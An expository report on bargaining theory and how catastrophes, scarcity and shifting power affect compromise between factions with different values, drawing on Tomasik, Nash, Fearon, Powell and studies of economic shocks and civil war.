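# How catastrophes and large population shifts affect bargaining and cooperation among agents with different values

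## Compromise between groups with different values: the basic model

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from cooperation. Its textbook cases are wages, prices and treaties, but it also applies to groups that have different values or rival plans for the future. In this report, a faction is a set of agents that share values and bargain together, such as a religion, a political movement or party, a people, a state, a species or a set of AI systems. A compromise is an arrangement that gives each faction more, by its own values, than it expects from continuing to fight for control.

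A catastrophe such as a plague or nuclear war can disrupt a compromise by wiping out one of the groups, impoverishing all of them, or destroying the courts that enforce their agreement. Migration, birth rates and the copying of digital minds can change the groups' relative sizes more slowly. In the extreme case, humans lose all control of the future to other agents.

The question of how catastrophes and population shifts affect compromise comes from two essays by Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering in the long run. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), he argued that factions competing for power can often expect more from a deal than from a winner-take-all fight. In a companion essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), he asked how disasters short of extinction would affect the chances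 of such deals. He suspected that these disasters could lead to war, and then to a hasty race for powerful AI. He leaned, with much hesitation, towards the view that preventing them is worthwhile but less useful than promoting compromise directly.

### Two ideologies and one future

Tomasik's main example has two factions. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including all the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wild habitat. Both are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with at least human ability in all areas, and Tomasik assumes that the winner can impose its values on everything within reach. If total victory is worth 100 to a faction and defeat is worth 0, a race with even odds has an expected value of 50 for each.

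Suppose the welfarists offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They also promise to keep some of every species and to add robot animals and simulated wildlife that do not suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would value this about 60% as much as total victory. Each side then gets about 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50.

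The numbers are invented, but the source of the gain is clear. Both factions care about wild nature but rank its parts differently, so each can give up what it values little and keep what it values most. Tomasik states that compromise benefits even someone who gives the other side's goals no moral weight.

People can make deals even when their aims directly conflict. The philosopher Toby Ord calls exchanges made possible by differences in moral outlook "moral trade". *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two colleagues, one about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and the other about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The donations would largely cancel out. If both people also think well of Oxfam, they can send it the $2,000 instead, and each will regard the world as better for it. The trade can work even when they disagree considerably about the facts. For example, if each donor believes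 that their own side's lobbyists are twice as effective as the other side's, both should still accept as long as they value a dollar to Oxfam more than a quarter of a dollar to their own cause.

The gains could be far larger than this. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, describes a case where most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia while a minority wants the greatest possible total wellbeing. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the minority gets every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want.

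### Where the deal lands

Knowing that some deal beats fighting does not settle which deal the parties will strike. Three ideas from bargaining theory narrow it down.

The disagreement point, (50, 50) in the example, is what each faction expects to get if they reach no deal. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no faction can gain unless another loses. The gains from compromise are what a deal gives the factions beyond the disagreement point, and the Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of those gains. As *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) makes clear, this product is meaningless without a specified disagreement point.

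Why a product? Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived it from a few conditions on what two rational bargainers, equal in skill and fully informed about each other's preferences, would agree to:

- They do not settle for an outcome if another would be better for both.
- If their situations are mirror images, they gain equally.
- Removing options they would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged.
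- Changing the scale on which either party measures its satisfaction makes no difference.

To prove this, we measure gains from the disagreement point and rescale them so that the outcome with the largest product of gains is at (1, 1). No available outcome can then have gains that sum to more than 2, because a lottery giving it a small enough probability, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product above 1. So the set of outcomes fits inside a square that is symmetrical about the line of equal gains and has one edge on the line where gains sum to 2. If everything in the square were available, the conditions about waste and symmetry would leave only (1, 1). Removing the extra options does not change that answer.

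Nash's example is a barter between two men, Bill and Jack, who own nine objects between them and have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5.

For the ecologists and welfarists Tomasik used a simple curve as the frontier. If u is the welfarists' score and v the ecologists' score, then

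v = 100 − u²/100.

At u = 50, the welfarists get half of what they want, while the ecologists still score 75 and lose only a quarter of theirs. A fight gives expected scores on the straight line u + v = 100, so the gains from compromise lie between that line and the curve.

Let p be the welfarists' power, meaning their probability of winning if the two groups fight. Fighting yields 100p for them and 100(1 − p) for the ecologists. With p = 0.5, the Nash solution maximises (u − 50)(v − 50). Substituting the frontier for v and setting the derivative to zero gives 3u² − 100u − 5,000 = 0, so u is about 60.8 and v about 63.1. The same steps work for any other value of p.

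| Welfarists' chance of winning | Expected from fighting (welfarists, ecologists) | Nash deal | Gain over fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80, 20 | 84.8, 28.1 | 4.8, 8.1 |
| 50% | 50, 50 | 60.8, 63.1 | 10.8, 13.1 |
| 20% | 20, 80 | 33.3, 88.9 | 13.3, 8.9 |
| 1% | 1, 99 | 6.1, 99.6 | 5.1, 0.6 |

Tomasik worked the 20:80 case in a table that moves in steps of two points, and so he reported it as (34, 88).

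When the welfarists' chance of winning falls from 50% to 20%, their share of the deal drops by 27 points. Yet their gain over fighting rises from 10.8 to 13.3, while the ecologists' gain shrinks from 13.1 to 8.9, so both groups still benefit from a deal. But in the bottom row, an ecologist faction that is 99% sure of winning gains only 0.6 points from a deal, and spending modest resources on negotiating and policing it would cancel that gain.

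*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as one alternative to Nash's rule. This solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. On Tomasik's curve the two rules give nearly the same result, with Kalai–Smorodinsky giving about (60.8, 63.0) at even odds and (33.5, 88.8) at 20:80. Nash's rule can also be justified without relying on his conditions. If two players take turns making offers, the deal they reach approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient.

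### When there is nothing to gain

The gains from compromise depend on the frontier bulging outward, which it does not always do. In Tomasik's example, one faction wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and the paperclip faction is twice as likely to win. Each values resources in proportion to their quantity, so it is neutral towards risk. The paperclip faction therefore values a guaranteed two-thirds of all resources as much as a two-thirds chance of everything, and the staple faction is equally indifferent between a guaranteed third and a one-third chance of everything. The frontier is a straight line, and the disagreement point already lies on it.

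Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) prove a related theorem in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They treat the moral theories a person finds credible as parties to a negotiation, each weighted by its credibility. If there are only two options, and the disagreement point is the worst available result for both theories, the Nash solution is the same as drawing lots between the options with those weights.

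The paperclip case is fragile, though, because it assumes that fighting destroys nothing. Let d be the fraction of the disputed resources that fighting destroys. With d at 10%, the contest is worth 60 and 30 to the two factions, while a peaceful split in proportion to their odds of winning gives them 66.7 and 33.3. Tomasik makes the same point about two evenly matched bull seals, which would do better to share a harem of 100 cows than to injure each other over it. A chance invention can also create a gain from compromise. If someone designs a staple with room for a paperclip inside, the staple faction can offer to fill its staples with paperclips in return for more than a third of the resources.

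A harder obstacle is a faction whose utility grows faster than its resources. Suppose a faction thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size, and let M be the total amount of matter. Half the matter gives it a value of M²/4, while a coin toss for all of it has an expected value of M²/2, so the faction will prefer the gamble to an even split. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

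Forethought gives more reason to worry about compromise, at least when value rises in proportion to resources. Compromise requires little sacrifice today because most people's wants have steeply diminishing returns. As a society grows enormously rich, it satisfies those wants and puts its remaining resources toward wants whose returns diminish slowly or not at all. Groups with wants of this second kind seem to have little to gain from compromise unless a single product serves both, such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Similar values may even make compromise harder. For example, two groups devoted to different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

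The gains from trade therefore depend a good deal on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, compared two versions of a trade between agents with equal resources and different values. The gains were larger when value rose with the logarithm of resources than when it rose with the square root, because logarithmic returns diminish faster.

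Sacred values also complicate trade. Many people would not give up a holy site or a position on abortion for any amount of money, and Tomasik notes that offering them money tends to make them less willing to compromise. They are more willing to concede one sacred value in exchange for another. So a deal that is possible in theory may fail if one side can offer only money. Ord suggests that a special currency, usable only for moral services, might ease the discomfort with such trades, but this is speculative, and nobody has shown that it would work in the disputes where it matters most.

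### Deals follow power

The compromise a faction will accept depends on p, not on the number of ecologists or welfarists, because a faction that expects 100p from fighting will refuse anything less. Tomasik suggests that p depends roughly on a faction's money, political and cultural influence, technology, and prospects for growth. He cites the political scientist James Fearon for the similar claim that states with full information should always prefer to settle on terms close to their odds of victory rather than go to war.

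A group's size matters when it affects p, the group's chance of prevailing, as it does through armies, tax revenue and votes. In this model, if a movement has 90% of the population but only a 20% chance of prevailing, its bargaining position depends on the 20%. Tomasik concedes that this conflicts with ordinary ideas of fairness and says he sees no way around it. Democracy reduces this conflict by giving larger groups more power, but only while the losers of elections accept the result.

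Power in this sense only partly determines the deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that a party with little to gain from agreement has a stronger bargaining position. A faction can also partly choose the disagreement point by threatening to make things worse. Forethought gives the example of someone indifferent to animals who threatens to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who cares about them. Treutlein shows that when parties can choose their fallback actions for bargaining advantage, the resulting Nash deal can be worse than if they had all acted separately. Tomasik's table leaves out threats, so it probably overstates how well factions do when their values are easy to hurt.

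### What a catastrophe can change

Forethought stresses that the result of any bargain depends sensitively on how power is distributed and on what would happen without agreement. Both can change over time, and a catastrophe can change them abruptly. A catastrophe can affect five parts of the model.

The deal depends partly on which factions exist and how strong each one is. A disaster that halves one side's chances moves the deal along the frontier, as in the table. With three or more factions, the Nash solution is not always stable. Treutlein shows that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only among its own members, so the disappearance or arrival of one faction may undo a deal among the rest.

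A disaster can also reduce the amount left to divide. If it destroyed half of everything that both ecologists and welfarists value, and changed nothing else, fighting at even odds would be worth 25 to each and the Nash deal about 30 and 32. The gains from compromise would also halve. Real disasters rarely shrink things so evenly, and they may change the shape of the frontier too.

How fast power shifts also matters. The welfarists get 33 from a deal struck at 20:80 and 61 from one at even odds. If they expect to reach even odds within a few years, they have reason to hold out now or reopen the bargain later, and the ecologists have reason to fear that they will. Tomasik compares the choice to a start-up deciding whether to sell early. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was lower than that.

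Parties are more likely to keep their word if they expect to go on dealing with each other. A one-off exchange is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by taking the benefit and cheating. Ord observes that regular checks, with the right to walk away, turn a single exchange into a series of unknown length. Each side then does better by being honest if enough rounds remain, but a party that doubts it will be around for them loses this reason to be honest.

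Finally, Nash assumed that promises would be enforced. In practice, enforcement is the main obstacle. Ord's remedies include contracts, money in escrow that a cheat would forfeit, and customs like the one that leads a greengrocer to give the right change. Even a rich and peaceful country can lack the institutions needed for such trades. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to take equal donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades. Its founder had asked the Federal Election Commission for legal advice, and the commissioners split three to three.

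## Scarcity and shorter time horizons

Uneven losses can damage a compromise more than losses that evenly shrink everything the factions value. People need a minimum of food, water or fuel to live, and a disaster may wipe out wages while leaving plenty to steal. A disaster can also shorten how long the factions expect to keep dealing with each other.

### When an equal share is too small

Suppose two equally strong groups each need 40 units of food to get through the winter. With 100 units, an even split gives each group 50 and both survive. Fighting would give each only a 50% chance of surviving, so both prefer to share. Now suppose blight cuts the supply to 60 units. An even split gives each group 30, and both starve. Fighting gives each a 50% chance of survival, as long as it destroys no more than a third of the food and so leaves the winner at least 40 units.

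An uneven split doesn't help, because if one group takes 40 units, the other gets 20 and would rather fight. The table shows what happens at three levels of supply if fighting destroys 20% of the food.

| Food available | Half share | Left after a fight | Chance of survival if they share | Chance of survival if they fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 80 | 100% | 50% |
| 60 | 30 | 48 | 0% | 50% |
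| 45 | 22.5 | 36 | 0% | 0% |

Fighting is attractive only between 50 and 80 units. Above that range both groups can survive, and below it even the winner of a fight would starve. So a worse disaster does not always give people more reason to fight.

Tomasik thought few agents would turn down an even split to gamble on getting everything. Scarcity can make ordinary people prefer the gamble, because half of what they need is worth almost nothing to them.

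The example depends on each group surviving or dying as a whole. If each group had 40 members who each needed one unit, 30 units would keep 30 of them alive. Drawing lots within each group would then give everyone a 75% chance of surviving, compared with 50% from fighting. The problem is therefore worst for resources that are useless below a certain amount, such as seed for next year's crop or fuel to keep a water system running.

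### Why the groups do not toss a coin

Even with 60 units, the groups would do better to toss a coin for all the food than to fight. Each would still have a 50% chance of winning, but the winner would get 60 units instead of 48. With 45 units, a coin toss would save one group, while a fight would save neither.

*War as a Commitment Problem*, by the political scientist Robert Powell, makes this argument for any prize that rivals cannot divide. If one state wins with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, war is worth p(1 − d) to that state and (1 − p)(1 − d) to its rival. Drawing lots with the same odds is worth p to the first state and 1 − p to its rival. Both states do better by drawing lots whenever fighting destroys any of the prize, even if they enjoy taking risks.

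Fearon treated indivisible prizes as a possible cause of war in their own right, but doubted that they mattered much in practice because states can usually link several issues or pay compensation. Powell later argued that they are a commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will eventually have reason to break it and nobody can prevent that.

The coin toss has this weakness. The losing group starves if it keeps its word and has a 50% chance of living if it attacks. Both groups know this before the toss, so neither can rely on the result. Powell compares the toss to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

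A neutral guard over the food store might make the toss work. An outsider with 20 units to spare could do better by bringing the total to 80, which would keep both groups alive without a toss.

A smaller supply can also cause fighting without any survival threshold. In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell described a government trying to buy off a rival that is strong now but expects to become weaker. Nobody can enforce the government's promises about later years, so it has to pay largely out of what it has today. If the rival needs 30 units to stay peaceful, a government whose supply falls from 50 units to 20 can no longer pay enough. The amount the rival demands does not fall in a bad year, because it depends on the future income that the rival could seize. Foreign aid or a loan could make up the difference.

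Powell gave coups as an example. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a government of the poor wants to buy off a rich elite with low taxes. In a slump a coup costs the elite little, and even a tax rate of zero may not prevent one. The elite also expects the government to raise taxes again once the economy recovers and the threat of a coup has passed.

### Cheaper recruits and smaller prizes

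Poverty has two opposite effects on the decision to fight. It lowers the income that a recruit gives up, which economists call the opportunity cost of fighting, but it also reduces what he can expect to plunder. Suppose a labourer earns 10 a month and could expect 8 from joining a militia, so he keeps working. If wages fall to 5 and the expected plunder stays at 8, he joins. If the expected plunder also falls, to 4, working still pays more and he stays in his job.

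How long the loss lasts also matters. In the model in Powell's chapter, war destroys all of the current year's income but only a fraction of later income. A single bad harvest therefore reduces the losses from fighting but leaves most of the gains from winning intact, whereas a permanent loss of income reduces both.

These effects are hard to measure because war also causes poverty. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, avoided this problem by using rainfall, which affects harvests but is not affected by civil wars. Farmers in the median African country irrigate only 1% of cropland, so dry years reduce national income. The study estimated how much economic growth varied with rainfall in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, then tested whether that variation in growth predicted civil conflict, defined as fighting involving the government that killed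 at least 25 people in battle in a year. By this measure, the countries were in conflict 27% of the time.

A five-percentage-point drop in economic growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points, an increase equal to nearly half the average risk. For wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, a drop in growth had a similar proportional effect in the same year. As a check, the researchers tested whether future rainfall predicted present growth or conflict, and it did not.

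Miguel and colleagues suggested that drought gave militias more underemployed young men to recruit. But poor governments also have weaker armies and worse roads, which makes rebellions harder to put down, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations. They also found that income shocks were about as dangerous in more democratic countries as in less democratic ones. This gives little support to the idea that elections protect compromise in a crisis, although only 15% of the observations came from countries classified as democracies.

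The size of the effect is very uncertain. Based on the study's margin of error, a five-point drop in growth could raise the risk of conflict by 2 to 24 percentage points. Even that range is doubtful, because rainfall was a fairly weak predictor of growth.

Ciccone (2011), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a comment on the original paper, made a more basic objection to its measure of drought, which was the change in rainfall from one year to the next. If rainfall goes from 100 to 130 and back to 100, the 23% fall looks like a drought, even though rainfall has only returned to normal. Ciccone found that conflict tended to follow high rainfall two years earlier, whereas if drought caused conflict, it should have followed low rainfall one year earlier. In data extended to 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and conflict.

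Miguel and Satyanath replied in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011), repeating the analysis with the amount of rain in each year. A five-point drop in growth now raised the risk by about 9.5 points, with somewhat weaker statistical support. They argued that people may react badly to a fall in income even when the fall only returns income to normal. They also found that rainfall no longer predicted African growth after 1999, so the lack of a link between rainfall and war in later years is weak evidence about the effects of poverty.

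That is a fair answer to the objection about recent data, but it also means the rainfall method works only for a particular period. Miguel and Satyanath also acknowledged that newly revised versions of the conflict and rainfall records differed substantially from the old ones. The rainfall evidence somewhat supports the idea that income losses cause conflict, but it does not support any precise estimate of how much.

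### Coffee, oil and the price of joining a war

World prices offer a better way to separate the two effects of poverty, because products differ in how much labour they need. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) compared Colombian municipalities that depended to different degrees on coffee, which takes a lot of labour, and on oil, which takes very little.

Between 1997 and 2003 the price of coffee fell by 68%. Dube and Vargas found that this lowered wages and increased violence most in the municipalities that grew the most coffee. When oil prices rose, local government revenue and violence both increased in the oil region. Violence increased in the coffee municipalities because people had lost income, and in the oil region because there was more to steal. Six other farm and natural-resource sectors showed the same pattern.

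*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) combined the results of 46 natural experiments. On average across all commodities, price changes had no effect on conflict. But higher farm prices reduced conflict, while higher oil prices increased it. So did higher prices for minerals that people can mine by hand and carry away easily, such as diamonds from riverbeds.

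Higher farm prices can greatly reduce conflict. Coffee prices rose by 190% from 1993 to 1998, and Blair and colleagues' estimate implies that this reduced attacks in the coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%. But when they allowed the true effect to differ from study to study, the average effect for farm products fell by more than half, and they could no longer rule out that it was zero. Some of this variation fits the theory. One study, for example, found that higher banana prices worsened conflict only around large plantations, not where small farms grew most of the crop.

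Most of these studies concern conflict in general. The meta-analysis found that farm prices had little effect on the start of full-scale civil wars. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, traced this to the way researchers had combined prices into an index for each country. He used data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. When he kept each product's weight in the index fixed, a typical rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) lowered the chance of a civil war starting by about 30%. The effect was not statistically significant when the weights changed with the country's exports.

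Ciccone has a good reason to prefer fixed weights. A country approaching war may export less of some products, and an index with changing weights would mix that decline with the effect of world prices. Still, if the evidence on large wars depends so much on this choice, it is weaker than the evidence on smaller conflicts.

The price studies suggest that a catastrophe could lead to war, as Tomasik suspected in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, but that the risk depends on what survives. A disaster that ruined farms and jobs but spared oil wells or grain stores would make fighters cheaper to recruit and leave something valuable to fight over. A disaster that destroyed the oil wells and grain stores too would carry less of this risk. But these studies measured ordinary swings in prices and incomes, such as a slump in coffee prices, and their findings may not hold for a shock as large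 as the collapse of world trade.

### A shorter future weakens promises

A catastrophe can also threaten the relationship between the factions. Let β be a faction's ordinary patience, meaning the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next year's benefits if it is sure to receive them. Let h be the chance each year that the relationship ends, whether through extinction, the collapse of a government or the destruction of one side. Next year's benefits then have a weight of

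δ = β(1 − h).

This weight is the discount factor. A faction that fears extinction in this way behaves as if it were less patient, even though its values have not changed.

The effect on promises is clearest in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each year, two factions either keep an agreement or cheat. Each gets 3 if both keep it and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each faction keeps the agreement until the other cheats, then cheats every year afterward.

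Cheating brings an immediate gain of 2, since the cheat gets 5 instead of 3. The cheat then loses 2 in every later year, when both get 1 instead of 3. Discounted, these losses total 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ). They match or exceed the gain only if δ is at least 0.5.

Two factions with β = 0.6 can therefore cooperate if nothing threatens the relationship. A 20% chance each year that the relationship will end lowers δ to 0.48, and each faction then does better by cheating. With these payoffs, the agreement breaks down once h rises above about 17%. More patient factions, with β = 0.95, could keep cooperating until h exceeded 47%.

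Scarcity can make the same agreement harder to keep. If a group needs stolen food to survive, cheating might be worth 7 instead of 5. This raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to two-thirds, so factions with β = 0.6 cannot cooperate even if the relationship is completely secure. But halving all four original payoffs leaves the requirement at 0.5.

The median answer in a 2008 survey that Tomasik cites put the risk of human extinction before 2100 at no more than 19%. Spread evenly over the period, that gives an h of about 0.23% a year, which would lower δ from 0.6 to 0.599. This would break only agreements that were already close to failing. The danger of a government falling or a trading partner collapsing can be far greater, especially in the middle of a crisis, so fear that a particular relationship will end is likely to undermine promises more than fear of human extinction does.

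A catastrophe with a known date would be worse for cooperation than a constant risk. Both factions would have reason to cheat in the last year, since nobody could punish them afterwards. Knowing this, they would have nothing to lose by cheating in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present.

When only one side is short of time, it also gets worse terms. In economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the standard model of bargaining by alternating offers, two sides with discount factors of 0.9 would divide 100 units about 53 to 47, and the side that makes the first offer would get the larger share. If hunger lowers the other side's discount factor to 0.72, the division becomes about 80 to 20. The hungry side's army may be as strong as before, but the hungry side is less able to wait for a better offer.

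### A longer future can also be worth fighting for

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that a long future can both help and hinder compromise. It makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for a better deal, because the parties will have to live with the terms for longer.

For example, suppose a faction can accept 40 units a year now, or refuse, get nothing this year and then receive 60 a year once its rival gives in. Waiting is better if 60δ is more than 40, so δ must be above two-thirds. A faction with β = 0.8 and no risk of the relationship ending would hold out. If the relationship had a 20% chance of ending each year, δ would fall to 0.64 and the faction would take the 40. That is still above the 0.5 needed to keep promises in the prisoner's dilemma. In these two examples, then, a moderate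 risk speeds up agreement without making it unenforceable. This works only in the narrow range of δ between 0.5 and two-thirds, and that range depends entirely on the payoffs.

A long future can also make victory more valuable. In *Can the Shadow of the Future Harm Cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) considered rivals whose current gains make them stronger later. The more such rivals care about the future, the more they put into fighting now.

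Patience has a similar effect in Powell's account of war between states whose relative power is changing. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance from next year on, and fighting destroys 10% of what is at stake. The state gains by attacking now only if its discount factor δ is above about 0.76. A state with β = 0.9 would attack. A 20% yearly risk that everything will end, the kind of risk that ruins cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, would lower its δ to 0.72, and it would keep the peace.

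According to Powell, a patient state might also attack to avoid the continuing cost of staying armed. Suppose deterring a rival costs 5 units a year, and a war that permanently removed the threat would cost 40 units once. At δ = 0.95, deterring the rival forever costs the equivalent of 100 units today, so war looks cheaper. At δ = 0.8, it costs only 25, which is less than the war.

Laboratory experiments support both sides of the argument. Researchers usually represent the future by a random draw after each round that decides whether the game continues, so they are testing something very close to h. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, surveyed experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that people cooperate more when another round is more likely. However, reaching the theoretical minimum for cooperation was often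 not enough. People cooperated more reliably when cooperation was the better choice even if they were quite unsure that their partner would cooperate. With the payoffs above, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or cheat from the start needs a δ of at least 0.6. For factions with β = 0.6, any risk that the game will end would put δ below that threshold.

Other games give the opposite result. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) had pairs of participants choose whether to settle or fight, and winning a fight gave an advantage in later rounds. Participants fought more often when the game was likely to last longer. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) studied bargaining between players whose relative strength changed over time and found that a higher chance of further rounds led to more wasteful outcomes.

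These findings are compatible because the games differed. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, every round offers the same choices and payoffs, so nobody can gain a lasting advantage by cheating. In the other two experiments, players' strength could change from one round to the next. A threat to the future should therefore do the most harm to agreements that rely on repeated good behaviour, such as trade between neighbours, and may even ease a struggle for permanent control. However, the participants played for modest sums, and the worst that could happen to them was that the game ended.

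## Sudden shifts in relative power

A catastrophe can weaken one faction within days while everyone expects it to recover within a few years. That expectation can lead to a war that both sides would rather avoid.

### Why costly wars are a puzzle

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight when a settlement would spare them the destruction of war. Suppose two countries dispute an income of 100 units a year. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would permanently destroy 20% of the income and leave the rest to the winner. On average, fighting is worth 48 units a year to the first country and 32 to the second. Any peaceful split that gives the first country between 48 and 68 units leaves both better off than fighting.

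The same is true of any costly war. The two sides' expected shares from fighting add up to only 1 − d, so a peaceful deal always leaves an extra d to share. Fearon showed that such deals exist under very broad conditions and found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still miss them. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't and have an incentive to bluff, or the two sides may face the commitment problem.

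Powell accepts that bluffing and uncertainty can start wars, but doubts that they explain long ones, because after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

Powell also thinks the standard models of uncertainty fit the start of the Second World War badly. In those models, a government that knew exactly what its opponent would settle for would always concede it rather than fight. But Britain became less willing to make concessions as it learned more about Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east.

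### Why an expected recovery invites attack

Now suppose the two countries are equally strong, and an epidemic kills many of one country's soldiers. That country's chance of winning a war falls to 20%, but new recruits will restore it to 50% next year. War would again destroy 20% of the income.

If the rival attacks now, it has an 80% chance of winning 80 units a year, an average of 64 units a year. If it waits, the stricken country could give it all 100 units this year. But from next year, the stricken country could get 40 units a year by fighting and would accept no less, leaving the rival with at most 60. Compared with war, waiting therefore gives the rival up to 36 units more this year but at least 4 units less in every later year. The later losses outweigh the immediate gain if the rival's discount factor δ is above 0.9.

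Both countries would prefer a deal that gave the rival 70 units a year forever to a war now. The stricken country would keep 30, compared with the 16 it can expect from fighting now. But once it recovered, it could get 40 by fighting, so it would demand more than 30. The rival can foresee this and can prevent it only by attacking first.

Powell derived a general condition for this kind of failure. Let T be the value today of all present and future income. Let W be what the stricken side can secure by force now, W′ what it can secure by force next year, and R what the rival can secure by force now.

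The stricken side can offer all of this year's income, plus whatever later income it will not be able to take back by force. The most it can credibly offer is therefore T − δW′, and the rival attacks if R is greater than this. Rearranging and subtracting W from both sides gives

δW′ − W > T − (W + R).

Bargaining fails when the amount the stricken side can secure by force grows by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is the amount that peace would save.

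To apply this to war, set each year's income to 1, so that T = 1/(1 − δ). The stricken side's chance of winning is p now and p + Δ from next year. Then

- W = p(1 − d)/(1 − δ)
- W′ = (p + Δ)(1 − d)/(1 − δ)
- R = (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

Putting these into the condition and multiplying by 1 − δ gives

δ(p + Δ)(1 − d) − p(1 − d) > d.

If the two sides are very patient, δ is close to 1 and the terms in p cancel, leaving

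Δ(1 − d) > d.

In the example, Δ is 0.3 and d is 0.2, so the shift of 0.24 exceeds the surplus of 0.2 and war follows. If the epidemic had instead reduced the country's chance of winning to 30%, the expected recovery would be 0.2 and the shift would be 0.16, which is too small to prevent a deal.

The table compares these cases with a loss that never heals.

| Stricken side's chance of winning | Rival's yearly income from attacking now | Most the rival could get each year after waiting | Result |
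|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 20% and stays there | 64 | 84 | Peace on new terms |
| Falls to 20%, then returns to 50% | 64 | 60 | War, if the rival is patient |
| Falls to 30%, then returns to 50% | 56 | 60 | Peace is possible |

A permanent loss changes the terms of a settlement, but both countries still have a reason to settle. Before the epidemic, the Nash solution would have given each country 50 units. Afterwards it would give the stricken country 26 and its rival 74. This is harsh on the victims of a disaster, but the rival gains nothing by hurrying to attack, since its advantage will be just as large next year.

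If war destroys a share d of the prize, the recovery needed to cause war is d/(1 − d). This is 25 percentage points when war destroys 20% of the prize and about 11 points when it destroys 10%. If war destroys half or more, no recovery is large enough. A disaster that reduced the losses from fighting, for example by leaving a border undefended, would therefore add to the danger from the recovery.

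### How speed and bargaining skill change the result

The same recovery is less dangerous when it takes longer. A rival with δ = 0.95 would attack a country that was going to regain 30 points in one year. If the recovery took three years, the stricken country could in principle give the rival all the income during those years. The rival would then average about 65.7 units a year, slightly more than the 64 it would get from war. A country that is gaining power can therefore usually compensate its rival more fully during a slow demographic shift than when it is rebuilding an army after an epidemic.

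But a country that has just suffered a disaster can't really hand over all its income, because its people have to eat.

The condition also assumes that the rival gets the best terms the recovered country would accept. In Powell's model of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If the recovered country made the offers instead, the rival in the last row of the table would get only the 40 units a year it could win by fighting after the recovery. Attacking now is worth 56 units a year, so a rival with δ above about 0.73 would attack even though the shift is below the threshold.

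Powell found a similar effect in a related model, where a state with more bargaining power got more of the surplus and could tolerate larger shifts against it. A shift below the formula's threshold is therefore safe only if the rival can expect a large enough share of what peace saves, while a shift above it makes war certain in this model if both sides are patient enough.

A catastrophe may also weaken a government facing rebels. In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (2004), Fearon argued that fluctuations in a state's strength can make deals on regional autonomy impossible. A weak government may offer autonomy sincerely, but rebels expect it to withdraw the offer when it regains strength. *Civil War Termination* (2013) adds that rebels who disband lose the means to punish a broken promise, whereas countries usually keep their armies after making peace. This gives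 rebels a reason to hold out for total victory.

Fearon also found that civil wars last longer when rebels earn money from contraband such as opium or diamonds. This fits the condition above, because that income lowers the cost of continuing to fight.

### First strikes and dangerous concessions

Power can also shift because one side misses its chance to attack. Suppose two equally strong countries are dividing an income of 100 units a year, and each has a 65% chance of winning a war if it strikes first and a 35% chance if it is struck first. If war destroys 20% of the income and the winner takes the rest, striking first is worth 52 units a year to each country. Making both willing to wait would take 104 units, so no division of the 100 units can do it.

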